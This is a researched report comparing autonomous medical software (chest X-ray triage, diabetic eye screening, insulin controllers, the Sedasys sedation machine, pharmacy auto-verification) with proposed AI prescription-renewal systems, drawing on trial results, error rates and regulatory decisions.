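The largest ChestLink study covered 82,761 British chest X-rays. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* bases its account of the study on a conference programme. The software confidently cleared 9,821 of the films that clinicians had called normal. It also classified as normal 426 films in which clinicians had reported an abnormality, and the researchers considered 15 of these disagreements clinically significant.

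| Study | Share of all films cleared | Serious misses per 1,000 cleared films | What counted as serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, primary care | 18 percent | 5 | Potentially significant, after a second reading |
| Denmark, hospitals | 9 percent | 8 (a single film) | Critical |
| United Kingdom, mixed | 12 percent | 1 to 2 | Clinically significant |

The last column makes these results hard to rank. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that radiology has no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray, and that what is normal for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease may not be normal for a healthy young one. They want professional consensus or regulatory guidance to settle the definition before hospitals let such software report X-rays on its own.

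### Certified, but not allowed to sign

Oxipit expected fully autonomous use of ChestLink to begin in early 2023. Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands, which helped test the software on about 20,000 films, had not begun using it that way when Oxipit published a case study of the hospital. Oxipit's *Transforming radiology workflows* explains that a physician must validate a diagnostic result before it reaches the patient or the referring doctor. ChestLink could report 15 to 20 percent of Leiden's films by itself, but the hospital uses it to sort the queue.

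British radiation rules also require a human to sign the final report, so autonomous reporting was still illegal in the United Kingdom in April 2026, according to Nash and colleagues. Europe therefore regulates products and practitioners separately, much as the United States does. Certification allowed ChestLink to be sold as a device, but other laws determined who could issue a report.

Nash and colleagues also point out that hospitals find errors in X-ray reports partly by comparing one reader with another, which would not work if the law changed and films had no human reader. They suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the films the software has cleared. They doubt that waiting for reports of harm would be enough, because staff seldom report problems with medical devices.

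### Later products and newer evidence

Competitors soon entered the category that the FDA created in 2018. The agency cleared EyeArt, from the American company Eyenuk, in 2020 (Bryant, 2020, *Eyenuk gets FDA nod for AI-based diabetic retinopathy screening tool*). *Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease* reports that EyeArt has a sensitivity of 96 percent and a specificity of 88 percent, and that it can separately detect vision-threatening disease. According to Innolitics, the FDA cleared AEYE Health's AEYE-DS in November 2022 for the same indication and camera as IDx-DR.

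These products test for almost the same thing as the first one, and progress has mostly made the test easier to give. AEYE-DS needs one image per eye instead of two. AEYE Health's *AEYE-DS Clinical Trials Published* (2026) reports that the system produced a result for 99 percent of patients in trials with portable and tabletop cameras. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, IDx-DR's manufacturer says that more than 1,000 clinics have adopted its system. The manufacturer also accepts liability for the results by contract, which is unusual.

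For chest X-rays, the best recent evidence comes from a British trial of a competing product made by Annalise. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran it silently at five hospital sites for a year, so its results could not affect anyone's care. It called 12,422 of 63,083 films normal, and experts found 31 clinically significant misses. That is 0.25 percent of the films called normal, or one in 400, which is the rate that matters to a patient whose film no radiologist will read. The researchers reported a miss rate of 0.05 percent, which is a share of all the films.

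Vasilev and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of autonomous sorting and calculated a combined sensitivity of 97.8 percent. They consider the technology ready for clinical practice, a more favorable conclusion than their evidence supports. Only two of the studies were prospective. The larger, from Moscow, has the same lead author as the review. Its results, as reconstructed in the review, include no false alarms among 315,201 normal films. The way the study counted its cases seems a more likely explanation for this than perfect performance.

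Nearly all of this evidence measures how well the software agrees with expert readers. A Spanish study of more than 42,000 patients comes closer to routine care because it compared eye screening before and after family doctors began using an AI tool. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence* reports that the doctors caught more cases with the tool. It is harder to find evidence that autonomous screening has prevented blindness, or that patients whose X-rays were wrongly cleared came to no harm.

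### How far this carries over to prescribing

IDx-DR detects from four photographs whether one disease has passed a fixed point on a scale. Renewing lisinopril for the woman with high blood pressure depends on her blood pressure, potassium, kidneys and other medicines. A developer could narrow the task by keeping a short formulary, the list of drugs the system may handle, and by refusing to renew without a recent blood test. The quality of the information would still be harder to control, because IDx-DR can reject a blurred photograph, but a chatbot has no equally simple way to detect that a patient forgot to mention a new medicine.

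Prescribing also lacks an equivalent of the Wisconsin reading centre. The agreement rate, the share of cases in which a clinician agrees with the software's decision, is an obvious but risky substitute. If IDx had compared its software in the eye trial with ophthalmologists who caught a third of the cases, correct positive results would have looked like errors, and software that missed the same cases as the doctors would have scored better. A stronger test would have several physicians and pharmacists review each renewal independently, with fresh laboratory results and without seeing the software's decision. It would cost more than counting agreements, and the reviewers would first have to decide what makes a renewal wrong, just as radiologists would have to decide what makes a film normal.

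Diagnostic and prescribing software differ most in what happens after the software decides. An unnecessary referral from IDx-DR means an extra appointment for the patient, and a missed case may be found a year later, usually before serious damage. If software wrongly renews a prescription, the patient goes home with a drug to take every day. Sending the request to a busy doctor also carries a risk, because the patient may run out of tablets while she waits.

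If 50 of 1,000 renewal requests should not go through unchanged, software with the same error rates as IDx-DR had in its trial would wrongly renew about six prescriptions and needlessly escalate about 99. Real renewal software could do much better or much worse. Whether six wrong renewals would be tolerable depends on the drug.

ChestLink is the best precedent for a developer of renewal software. It handles only the easy cases and refers the rest, and a renewal system could likewise handle only stable patients on low-risk drugs. But even when ChestLink's report is correct, a doctor still decides what to do next. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if his chest X-ray is normal. The doctor who ordered the X-ray knows about the cough and can arrange the scan. IDx-DR likewise reports to a primary care provider, who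 remains responsible for the patient's diabetes. Both products replace a specialist's reading but leave treatment decisions to a clinician, whereas autonomous renewal software would make the treatment decision itself.

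## Software that sets drug doses: insulin controllers and the Sedasys machine

Some software already makes treatment decisions itself. An automated insulin pump can change a patient's dose every five minutes without a clinician approving each one. The FDA has authorised several such systems as medical devices. It has also cleared apps that tell patients how much insulin to inject between appointments. In 2013 it approved Sedasys, a machine that gave the sedative propofol during endoscopies, in which a doctor examines the gut with a camera.

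### How an insulin controller works

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they must take it as a drug. Too much insulin causes low blood glucose, or hypoglycaemia, which can make a person lose consciousness. Too little can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids called ketones. The right dose changes with meals, exercise and sleep, so a doctor can't set it for a year, as she might with a blood pressure drug like lisinopril.

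An automated insulin system consists of a glucose sensor worn on the body, a pump that delivers insulin under the skin, and software, called a controller, that connects them. Control-IQ, from the American company Tandem Diabetes Care, is a controller that runs on the pump. According to Innolitics' *DEN190034* (2019), a copy of the FDA's decision memo, the controller predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead every five minutes, using past readings, the insulin already delivered and information from the user, such as a sleep schedule. After each prediction, it adjusts the basal insulin, the steady background supply.

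Tandem Diabetes Care's *Control-IQ Technology*, a reference sheet for users, lists the predicted glucose levels at which the pump changes insulin delivery. The pump keeps to its programmed basal rate between 112.5 and 160 mg/dL, delivers less below that range, and stops below 70. Above 160 it delivers more, and above 180 the controller can add a correction bolus, a single extra dose. It calculates how much insulin would bring glucose down to 110 and gives 60 percent of that amount, but never within 60 minutes of another bolus.

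Suppose a man's programmed basal rate is 0.8 units an hour, and one unit of insulin lowers his glucose by about 50 mg/dL. He eats a snack and forgets to enter it in the pump. The readings below are invented, but the pump's responses follow Tandem's thresholds.

| Time | Sensor reading (mg/dL) | Prediction for 30 minutes later | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | 130 | 145 | Keeps the basal rate at 0.8 units an hour |
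| 2:30 | 160 | 175 | Raises the basal rate |
| 3:00 | 190 | 210 | Gives a correction bolus of 1.2 units |
| 3:30 | 200 | 190 | Gives no second bolus, because only 30 minutes have passed, but keeps the basal rate high |
| 4:30 | 130 | 105 | Lowers the basal rate |
| 5:00 | 95 | 65 | Stops basal insulin |
| 5:20 | No data since 5:00 | None | Returns to manual mode |

If no earlier bolus is still working at 3:00, bringing 210 down to 110 takes 2 units, and 60 percent of that is 1.2.

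The fallback in the last row comes from a guide by PANTHER, a diabetes technology programme. After 20 minutes without sensor data, the pump reverts to manual mode and the man gets his programmed 0.8 units an hour again. This default is sensible but not always safe. His glucose was falling when the signal disappeared, so he would have to notice the problem and stop the insulin himself.

Control-IQ still depends on people. Patients must give themselves insulin for meals. A clinician must prescribe the device and help the patient work out their total daily insulin, which the software needs before it can start. The clinician can review the pump's logs afterwards but does not approve doses in advance, so the software acts autonomously.

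Competing controllers have different limits, according to a comparison by ADCES (2026), an American association of diabetes educators. One can give correction doses every five minutes once glucose passes 120 mg/dL. Another gives no automatic boluses but can raise basal insulin to 400 percent of its usual rate.

### The FDA's category for glucose controllers

Before Tandem's products, the FDA had approved automated insulin systems only as complete packages, in class III. In December 2019 it granted Tandem's De Novo request and put Control-IQ in class II. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) added the new category to federal regulations. It covers devices that calculate drug doses from glucose and other measurements and command a pump to deliver them. An interoperable controller can work with separately authorised sensors and pumps. Later controllers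 can enter the category through a 510(k). European law, by contrast, puts closed-loop systems in its highest risk class.

Many of the special controls address ways the loop could fail. The controller may connect only to glucose sensors and pumps that the FDA has cleared for this kind of use, unless the agency accepts an alternative. It must keep treatment safe when a connection drops, and it must log commands, malfunctions and alarms so that investigators can work out which component failed. Because several manufacturers may be involved, the developer needs a plan for who will handle complaints and report adverse events.

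The developer must also provide clinical data from people representative of the intended users, and a study showing that such people can operate the product safely. The label must name the compatible insulins and describe the severe hypoglycaemia and ketoacidosis seen in the trial. If the FDA considers it necessary, the developer must keep collecting data after sales begin.

Nothing on the list requires a clinician to approve doses. Health care providers appear on it mainly as people the company must train, partly so they can choose suitable patients.

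### What the Control-IQ trial found

Brown, Kovatchev and Beck (2019) randomly assigned 168 patients, aged 14 to 71, at seven American centres. Two-thirds used Control-IQ, and the rest used a glucose sensor and a pump that did not adjust insulin automatically. A federal institute paid for the trial, and Tandem supplied the closed-loop equipment.

Over six months, the Control-IQ group spent 71 percent of the time in the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, up from 61 percent beforehand. The control group stayed at 59 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or 2.6 hours a day. Patients on Control-IQ also spent 13 fewer minutes a day below 70. The gap between the groups was widest at 5 a.m., when most patients would have been asleep and unable to adjust their own doses.

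Neither group had a case of severe hypoglycaemia. One patient on Control-IQ developed ketoacidosis after a failure of the infusion set, the tubing that carries insulin into the body. Such a failure can prevent a patient from receiving insulin even when the controller orders the correct dose.

The FDA's memo also records 13 reportable episodes of high glucose or raised ketones with Control-IQ, against two in the control group, which was half the size. The FDA suspected that patients in the two groups had reported their problems differently. Home meters recorded similar numbers of raised ketone readings in each group, 14 and 15, which would favour Control-IQ after adjusting for group size. The agency did not consider the question settled.

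The software failed twice during the trial. One fault wrongly stopped basal insulin and gave inappropriate correction doses, and several patients received too much insulin. The other wrongly suspended insulin for about 45 people, roughly 40 percent of those using the product, and one of them developed raised ketones. Tandem corrected both faults with software patches. Brown and colleagues report that a suspension in March 2019 kept 33 patients from using the automatic mode for up to four weeks. The patients could go back to running their pumps manually, which limited the harm.

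A trial of 168 people is also too small to measure rare harms. Its participants were unusually well educated. In the Control-IQ group, 86 percent had at least a bachelor's degree or, if they were minors, had a caregiver with one. The FDA therefore ordered a follow-up study of at least 1,354 users for a year to measure severe hypoglycaemia and ketoacidosis in ordinary use. It also warned that wrong calculations, delayed insulin and security weaknesses remained possible, according to Health Data Management's *FDA clears interoperable automated glycemic controller*.

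The FDA has since extended automated dosing to type 2 diabetes, in which the body still makes some insulin but responds poorly to it. The agency cleared a controller made by Insulet after reviewing a 13-week study of 289 adults.

### Adjusting insulin between appointments

Many people with type 2 diabetes inject insulin rather than use a pump, and their doctors often adjust the dose only at appointments three to six months apart. Software can recalculate the dose between appointments and give the patient a new dose to inject. It adjusts the dose less often than an automated pump does, and the patient still does the injecting.

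The strongest trial is of d-Nav, a glucose meter that also determines the next insulin dose. Bergenstal, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *Automated insulin dosing guidance to optimise insulin management*, randomly assigned 181 patients at three American diabetes centres to professional support with or without d-Nav. Both groups had seven contacts with staff in six months. HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over about three months, fell by 1.0 percentage point with d-Nav and by 0.3 without it. Hypoglycaemia was equally common in both groups, at 0.29 events a month. The trial shows that d-Nav helps when professionals are also involved, but it did not test d-Nav without them.

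*Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) describes a Stanford University system that adjusted insulin doses by talking with patients. A clinician chose each patient's starting dose, target glucose range and rules for changing the dose. Every day, patients told an Amazon smart speaker their glucose reading and recent insulin use, and the speaker told them how much to take. The software applied fixed rules from medical guidelines, so the same answers always produced the same dose.

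Only 32 people took part in the trial, which lasted eight weeks. Thirteen of the 16 who used the speaker reached their glucose target, compared with four of the 16 who received ordinary care. The speaker group had 11 episodes of mild hypoglycaemia, after which the software lowered the dose, and the ordinary-care group had ten. Nobody had a severe episode. The software changed doses an average of 7.3 times per patient, compared with 1.6 times for clinicians. Since it followed published guidelines, its better results probably came from these more frequent changes rather than from better judgement.

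Results in type 1 diabetes are mixed. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses* reports a trial of 84 adults in which weekly advice from an app lowered HbA1c by 0.4 percentage points more than a basic dose calculator. But a review, *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, describes a trial of 33 adults in which the program ABC4D did no better than an ordinary calculator. Participants accepted 79 percent of ABC4D's recommended meal doses, compared with 94 percent of the calculator's. Patients who inject their own insulin can refuse a dose that looks wrong, which protects them when the software makes a mistake but can also lead them to reject correct doses.

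The FDA cleared two more of these products in late 2025. Dexcom (2025) announced in November that its Smart Basal feature would calculate a daily dose of long-acting insulin from glucose sensor readings. A clinician sets the first dose and decides how much the software should reduce the dose after a low reading. Once glucose stays in the target range, the patient gets a final dose and the program ends.

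UpDoc, cleared on December 23, resembles the Stanford system. Patients report their glucose, meals and symptoms by voice or text and receive insulin instructions. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, a large language model conducts the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. The law firm McGuireWoods says the company announced the clearance only in June 2026, when it called UpDoc the first cleared product with patient-facing language models. In July, the FDA said it had authorised no AI chatbots. That could still be true if the agency regarded the dose calculation as the medical function and the conversation as a way of entering data.

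The FDA cleared UpDoc on thin evidence. The agency's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists no clinical study of UpDoc, because the company relied on the software's similarity to d-Nav. The company still had to show that patients and clinicians could use UpDoc safely. This matters more for software that talks with patients than for a meter, because a patient can misread a number or the software can misunderstand her.

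The FDA also approved a list of changes in advance. UpDoc may add languages, support new insulins and raise the maximum dose that clinicians can select, provided it tests each change and leaves the core dosing logic unchanged. This gives UpDoc more freedom than the makers of IDx-DR received.

These apps resemble renewal software in that a clinician approves a protocol rather than each decision, but the protocol is specific to one patient. For every UpDoc patient, the clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rules for adjustment.

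### Sedasys

Propofol works and wears off quickly, but too much can stop a patient's breathing. Its American label allows only people trained in general anaesthesia to give it. Ethicon Endo-Surgery, a Johnson & Johnson company, designed Sedasys so that a gastroenterologist and a nurse without that training could give the drug to relatively healthy adults.

The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes how Sedasys worked. A clinician entered a dose rate, initially no more than 75 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The machine calculated a first dose from the patient's weight, delivered it over three minutes and then continued at the chosen rate. It monitored oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. It also used a sound and a vibrating handset to prompt the patient to press a button, and limited increases in the rate based on the response. Clinicians had to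 wait three minutes between increases.

If oxygen saturation fell to 92 percent, Sedasys paused the propofol and later resumed it at a lower rate. If the patient stopped breathing or her oxygen fell further, it stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it. For low blood pressure, it only sounded an alarm and left the response to the clinician, because the cause might be a reflex rather than the propofol. The machine could therefore reduce a dose by itself, but a person had to choose any increase. The FDA described this as semi-autonomous control.

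In 2007 Ethicon tested the machine in a trial of 1,000 patients at eight sites, about half of whom received the usual combination of a benzodiazepine and an opioid instead. The main measure combined how often, how far and for how long patients' oxygen levels dropped. Sedasys did better among colonoscopy patients, and the results pointed the same way for examinations of the stomach and upper gut. However, deeper sedation than intended was more common among Sedasys patients.

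In May 2009, the FDA's outside advisers supported approving Sedasys if the label required a three-person team, according to The Gray Sheet's *J&J’s Computer-Assisted Sedation System Gets FDA Panel Nod*. The FDA rejected the machine anyway. Johnson & Johnson disclosed the decision to analysts and appealed, according to AORN's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System*. The American Society of Anesthesiologists supported the rejection. Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* reports that the society complained of too little safety data and doubted that the machine could prevent or manage a loss of consciousness. The society's members stood to lose work if Sedasys succeeded, but the FDA shared its concern about deep sedation.

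Johnson & Johnson withdrew the appeal after the FDA agreed to reconsider the application (The Gray Sheet's *FDA To Re-Open J&J’s Rejected Sedasys PMA Without Dispute Panel Input*), and the FDA approved Sedasys as a class III device on May 3, 2013. The approval required whoever gave the sedation to be trained in propofol and in managing a blocked airway, and an anaesthesia professional to be on site and immediately available.

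To get the second restriction lifted, Ethicon had to complete two more studies. One, with 866 patients, had to find no confirmed case of staff failing to respond to an alarm. The other, with 7,430 patients, had to show that anaesthesia professionals needed to rescue no more than one patient in 1,000. The FDA was therefore willing to drop the requirement for a specialist eventually, but it wanted evidence about how the remaining staff behaved as well as how the machine performed.

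Sedasys was not on the market long enough for that to matter. In *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System* (2013), Johnson & Johnson promised a limited launch from 2014 and estimated that 15 million Americans were candidates for the procedures. PlainRecalls' *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System* (2015) lists a recall in Class I, the FDA's most serious category, that began in May 2015. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling the machine in March 2016.

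AORN's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System* reports that only a handful of facilities received Sedasys at first and that few others followed. *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system*, from Becker's ASC Review, also mentions opposition from anaesthesiologists and a restructuring of Johnson & Johnson's device business. The FDA's conditions probably hurt sales too, because clinics bought Sedasys to save on anaesthesia staff but still had to keep a member of that staff in the building.

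### What a renewal by questionnaire lacks

The FDA allowed these products different amounts of autonomy, but they share several safeguards. The table compares the products with software that renews the lisinopril prescription after asking the patient some questions.

| | Control-IQ | Insulin apps | Sedasys | Renewal by questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for the decision | Glucose sensor | Glucose sensor, or meter readings the patient may report | Oxygen, breathing and other vital signs | The patient's answers and any earlier test results |
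| Time until the next check | 5 minutes | Usually a day | Seconds | Possibly months |
| Limit on the dose | Partial corrections, at most one an hour | Maximum or adjustment rules set by a clinician | Capped starting rate and a wait between increases | The existing dose |
| Who started the treatment | A clinician | A clinician | A clinician in the room | The doctor who wrote the initial prescription |

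Renewal software does well on the last two. It continues a drug a doctor chose, at a dose the patient has already taken for some time, and cannot increase that dose. Control-IQ could far more easily overdose a patient.

The questionnaire includes no measurement and no quick way to discover a mistake. If Control-IQ gives too much insulin, the sensor shows glucose falling within minutes, and the software stops the supply. But the woman may feel nothing if renewal software overlooks rising potassium, so her answers at the next renewal could be as reassuring as before.

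How quickly software needs feedback depends on the drug, because the next measurement has to arrive before the harm does. Insulin can cause serious harm within hours, so a daily check would be useless in a pump, while long-term problems with lisinopril usually leave more time. Nayak and colleagues suggest extending their approach to high blood pressure, and a home monitor could provide regular readings. Those readings would show whether lisinopril was working, but not whether it was raising the patient's potassium. The software would need a recent blood test for that, and someone would have to order the next one.

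## Pharmacists' checks and what happens when they are removed

Pharmacists already verify most prescriptions. Their check is the closest existing equivalent to the physician's review that Doctronic plans to drop from its renewals. Hospitals have been removing the pharmacist's check from selected orders for years, and some have counted the errors that followed.

### Accuracy and appropriateness

A pharmacist checks an order for accuracy and appropriateness. Checking accuracy means confirming that the bottle matches the prescription. For example, a woman prescribed 10-milligram lisinopril tablets for high blood pressure should get that drug at that strength, with her own name on the label. Much of this work is visual. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* describes how pharmacists inspect the filled medicine and compare it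 with the drug on the prescription.

To check appropriateness, the pharmacist decides whether this patient should take this drug now. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System*, which covers American and Finnish hospitals, lists the factors she considers as the patient's kidney function, age, sex, weight, allergies and other medicines, along with the dose, route, frequency and duration. Lisinopril can harm a woman whose potassium has risen, even if the bottle was filled correctly. Renewal software doesn't handle the tablets, so its mistakes will mostly concern appropriateness.

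For six weeks in early 2019, pharmacists at 11 American hospitals logged 7,187 prescribing errors that they found while verifying inpatient orders (Cabri, Barsegyan and colleagues, 2021). The count includes only errors for which the physician accepted the correction. Reviewers at each hospital judged that 3,349 of these could have caused serious harm and that another 175 could have been life-threatening. In one case, someone changing a patient's insulin ordered 16 units per kilogram, or 984 units in total, instead of 16 units.

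Pharmacists at the median hospital caught 39 errors per 1,000 patient days, but the rate ranged from 4 to 87 across hospitals. Logging was voluntary, so some of that spread probably comes from differences in record-keeping. Cabri and colleagues also could not count the errors that pharmacists missed.

### The hospital rule and its exceptions

Hospitals that treat Medicare patients must meet conditions set by the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services. These conditions require supervision of all compounding, packaging and dispensing of drugs, and inspectors expect a pharmacist to review nearly every order in advance. The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits hospitals, has a similar requirement. Its *Medication Dispensing*, guidance for small rural hospitals, rejects any blanket practice of letting software verify selected drugs.

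The guidance lets a hospital skip the pharmacist's advance review in two situations. The first is when waiting for the review could harm the patient, though the hospital must make sure that staff do not use this exception for convenience. The second is when a licensed practitioner controls the ordering, preparation and administration of the drug, as may happen in an emergency department.

Some hospital pharmacies close at night. The Joint Commission's *Effectively Managing Medications* requires another qualified professional to review orders during those hours and a pharmacist to review them all when the pharmacy reopens. Many wards have automated cabinets that let a nurse take a drug before a pharmacist has verified the order. This is called an override, and hospitals must review whether overrides were appropriate.

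These exceptions all rely on a clinician being close to the patient. A doctor who gives a drug in an emergency department can see how the patient responds, but nobody is watching a patient who renews her lisinopril from home. A company therefore could not easily use the hospital exceptions as a model for unreviewed renewals.

### Automatic verification of low-risk orders

Auto-verification software checks a new order against rules and, if it passes, releases it without a pharmacist's review. Babcock and Nelson's *Analysis of Auto-Verified Medication Orders* cites a 2019 survey in which about 62 percent of hospitals used such software. Becker's Hospital Review's *A ‘catch-22’ in hospital drug autoverification* reports that its use is growing and that the industry has no common guideline. The 62 percent figure is surprisingly high given the Joint Commission's position, though a hospital can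 comply by limiting the software to places such as the emergency department.

Vanderbilt University Medical Center's rules are one example of what a hospital may consider safe to release without a pharmacist's check. Its software always passes imaging contrast, infant formula, unchanged dialysis orders and orders from certain areas. It holds systemic antibiotics in the adult and psychiatric hospitals, and any order that sets off a serious warning, until a pharmacist reviews them. In September 2021, alerts stopped auto-verification 401 times, nearly half of them because of a possible allergy. Renewal software with a formulary and an escalation rule works similarly.

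In *Design and evaluation of an electronic prospective medication order review system*, Ojha, Anderson and colleagues describe a Mayo Clinic test of such rules, which they wrote for ten common hospital drugs, including acetaminophen, haloperidol and potassium chloride. The rules ran in the background for five days in April 2022 and released no orders. Pharmacists, who could not see the results, reviewed the same 13,404 orders as usual.

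The pharmacists approved 13,133 orders, and the other 271 were changed or cancelled. The rules would have released 7,388 of the approved orders and 105 of the 271. About 14 of every 1,000 orders released by the software would therefore have been ones that were changed or cancelled under human review.

Most of those 105 orders look harmless. In 51, the change was to the schedule. In 19, the pharmacist and the software both noticed a duplicate order but kept different copies. The researchers found no significant safety concern in any of them.

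Ojha and colleagues' conclusion that the rules sorted orders effectively is too generous. The rules held back 44 percent of the orders that pharmacists approved, but reduced problem orders only from 20 per 1,000 to 14. Pharmacists' decisions were also assumed to be correct in the comparison, although the median review took ten seconds. As with any agreement rate, an error that both the pharmacist and the rules missed counts as a success.

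At a Chinese pharmacy centre that prepares intravenous drugs, pharmacists rechecked prescriptions that review software had already approved. *The impact of pharmacist oriented mode on risk control* reports that they found 94 improper prescriptions among 39,798 in a control group and 400 among 39,810 under a new pharmacist-led system. The 400 included 44 for the wrong drug and 46 with the wrong dose. Unless improper prescriptions had become about four times as common, the pharmacists in the second group were checking more thoroughly. Many similar errors probably went unnoticed in the control group, which would have made the software look safer than it was.

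### Technicians who check technicians

In a community pharmacy, a technician often fills the bottle and a pharmacist checks it. Wisconsin tested having a second, specially validated technician do the check instead. *Advancing Community Pharmacy Practice* reports audits from before and after the change. Pharmacists missed errors in 0.16 percent of 12,891 prescriptions, or about one in 600, while technicians missed them in 0.01 percent of 27,447, or about one in 10,000.

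This is good evidence that checking a bottle against a prescription does not require a pharmacist's degree. The technicians may have had an advantage, because they could concentrate on one task. But the audits measured only accuracy. The pharmacist still had to decide whether each prescription was appropriate, check the data entry and counsel the patient, so the pilot did not test what happens when nobody with clinical training considers the patient.

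The change was meant to free pharmacists for that clinical work. *Iowa Code 2026, Section 155A.33A* (Iowa Legislature, 2026) has a similar aim. It lets the state pharmacy board require a pharmacy to show that it will move its pharmacists' on-site hours to patient care without reducing them. A regulator could ask a company that removes physicians from routine renewals what those physicians will do instead.

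### Release before review in emergency departments

Emergency departments have argued with the Joint Commission for two decades about whether pharmacists must review drug orders before the drugs are given. According to Relias Media's *Here's how JCAHO defines compliance*, the commission's original standard exempted orders under a practitioner's direct control. Emergency medicine groups still objected to it. The commission then let departments give drugs first if a pharmacist reviewed the orders within 48 hours. It suspended this exception on April 9, 2007, according to Drug Topics' *Joint Commission flip flops ED medication reviews*.

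The concession resembled the "acts with later review" level of autonomy. A 48-hour review could at least reveal that a doctor keeps making the same mistake.

*Effect of pharmacists on medication errors in an emergency department* (Brown, Barnes and Beasley, 2008) found that advance review reduced the likelihood of errors by 66 percent. *Pharmacy Optimization of Antibiotic Verification and Preparation for Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (Esadah, Ferguson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a meta-analysis of 13 studies put the reduction from pharmacists' work in emergency departments at about 37 percent.

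Two other studies looked directly at orders that software had released. *Retrospective review for medication dose errors in pediatric emergency department medication orders* (Todd, Thompson and Russell, 2020) searched a year of records at one children's emergency department, where 71 percent of orders bypassed the pharmacist. *Auto-verification Resulting in Medication Errors in the Emergency Department* (Ellison, Moore and colleagues, 2025) drew random samples of orders that software or pharmacists had verified at several sites over three months. For adults, it included only orders for antibiotics and anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots.

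| Patients | Errors in auto-verified orders | Errors in pharmacist-verified orders | How the researchers looked for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults (Ellison and colleagues) | 32 of 251, or 127 per 1,000 | 10 of 251, or 40 per 1,000 | Assessed each order's drug, dose, frequency and indication, and looked for duplicates |
| Children (Ellison and colleagues) | 14 of 251, or 56 per 1,000 | 4 of 250, or 16 per 1,000 | The same |
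| Children (Todd and colleagues) | 107 of 32,928, or 3 per 1,000 | No comparison group | Searched for doses more than 20 percent outside the standard range, then read the charts |

The two error rates for children differ by a factor of 17, and the differences shown in the last column probably explain much of the gap. A search for unusual doses will miss a normal dose of a drug the child does not need. Todd and colleagues also set aside 569 orders for the anti-nausea drug ondansetron, most of them for doses rounded down to 4 milligrams. That was reasonable, but it shows how much an error rate can depend on what researchers count.

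Neither study suggests that auto-verification often causes serious injury. In one year of records from the children's department, 47 wrong doses reached a patient and none caused identifiable harm. Ellison and colleagues classified ten of the 46 errors in auto-verified orders as near misses, and most of the others presumably reached patients. Half of the adult errors and 11 of the 14 errors in children were wrong doses. Only 49 percent of the adults and 18 percent of the children with auto-verified orders had their kidney function evaluated.

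The threefold difference between auto-verified and pharmacist-verified orders is the best direct estimate of how much the pharmacist's check helps, but it comes from a conference abstract and is imprecise. For children, the true ratio could be anywhere from just above 1 to 10. The two groups also contained different drugs, so some of the difference may be due to which drugs the hospitals chose to auto-verify.

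Hospitals skip the pharmacist's check mainly to save time, but skipping it may save less time than they expect. At a children's hospital in Pittsburgh, Esadah and colleagues reorganised the pharmacy's queue so that pharmacists verified 93 percent of emergency antibiotic orders before a nurse gave the drug, up from 63 percent. The median wait for a first intravenous antibiotic barely changed, from 50 minutes to 51. They did not record the errors that pharmacists caught, so their results show that checking orders first is feasible but not how much safer it made patients.

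### What before-and-after studies cannot show

The 66 percent reduction comes from comparing one emergency department, at a 426-bed hospital in rural North Carolina, before and after pharmacists started working there. Brown and colleagues write that the pharmacists also advised clinicians, taught staff and educated patients. A doctor who asks the pharmacist about a dose before ordering it will make fewer errors, even if nobody reviews the order afterwards. The study therefore measures the effect of having a pharmacist in the department, which is probably larger than the effect of checking orders alone.

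Hospitals also tend to change several things at once. The hospital studied in *The incidence and severity of errors in pharmacist-written discharge medication orders* introduced electronic prescribing at the same time as its pharmacists began writing patients' discharge orders. The researchers warned against comparing error rates before and after, because nobody could tell which change had caused any difference.

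A new check can also change how many errors people notice. Providence Portland Medical Center in Oregon let most emergency department orders bypass pharmacists until August 2024, when it began requiring pharmacists to review nearly all of them. *Impact of restricting medication auto-verification on patient safety in the emergency department* (2026) describes a study, still under way in April, that compares safety events involving the antibiotic ceftriaxone in the years before and after the change. Pharmacists who now read every ceftriaxone order may report mistakes that used to go unseen, so reported events could rise even if patients are safer.

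Reported errors may fall after physicians stop reviewing AI renewals, either because the software has improved or because fewer people are in a position to notice its mistakes. The Mayo Clinic's design avoids this problem because humans and software judged the same orders at the same time.

### Supplying a drug on dispensing history alone

Pharmacists sometimes continue a treatment without a prescriber. Most American states allow a pharmacist to supply more of a long-term medicine if a patient runs out and the pharmacist cannot reach her doctor, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Only Arizona and Oklahoma limit this to declared emergencies.

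Utah's rule covers any drug the patient is currently using and the pharmacy has on file, except controlled substances. The pharmacist may supply 30 days' worth or the quantity last dispensed. Utah calls this an emergency refill, but in effect the pharmacist issues a short renewal herself, after checking little more than the patient's dispensing history.

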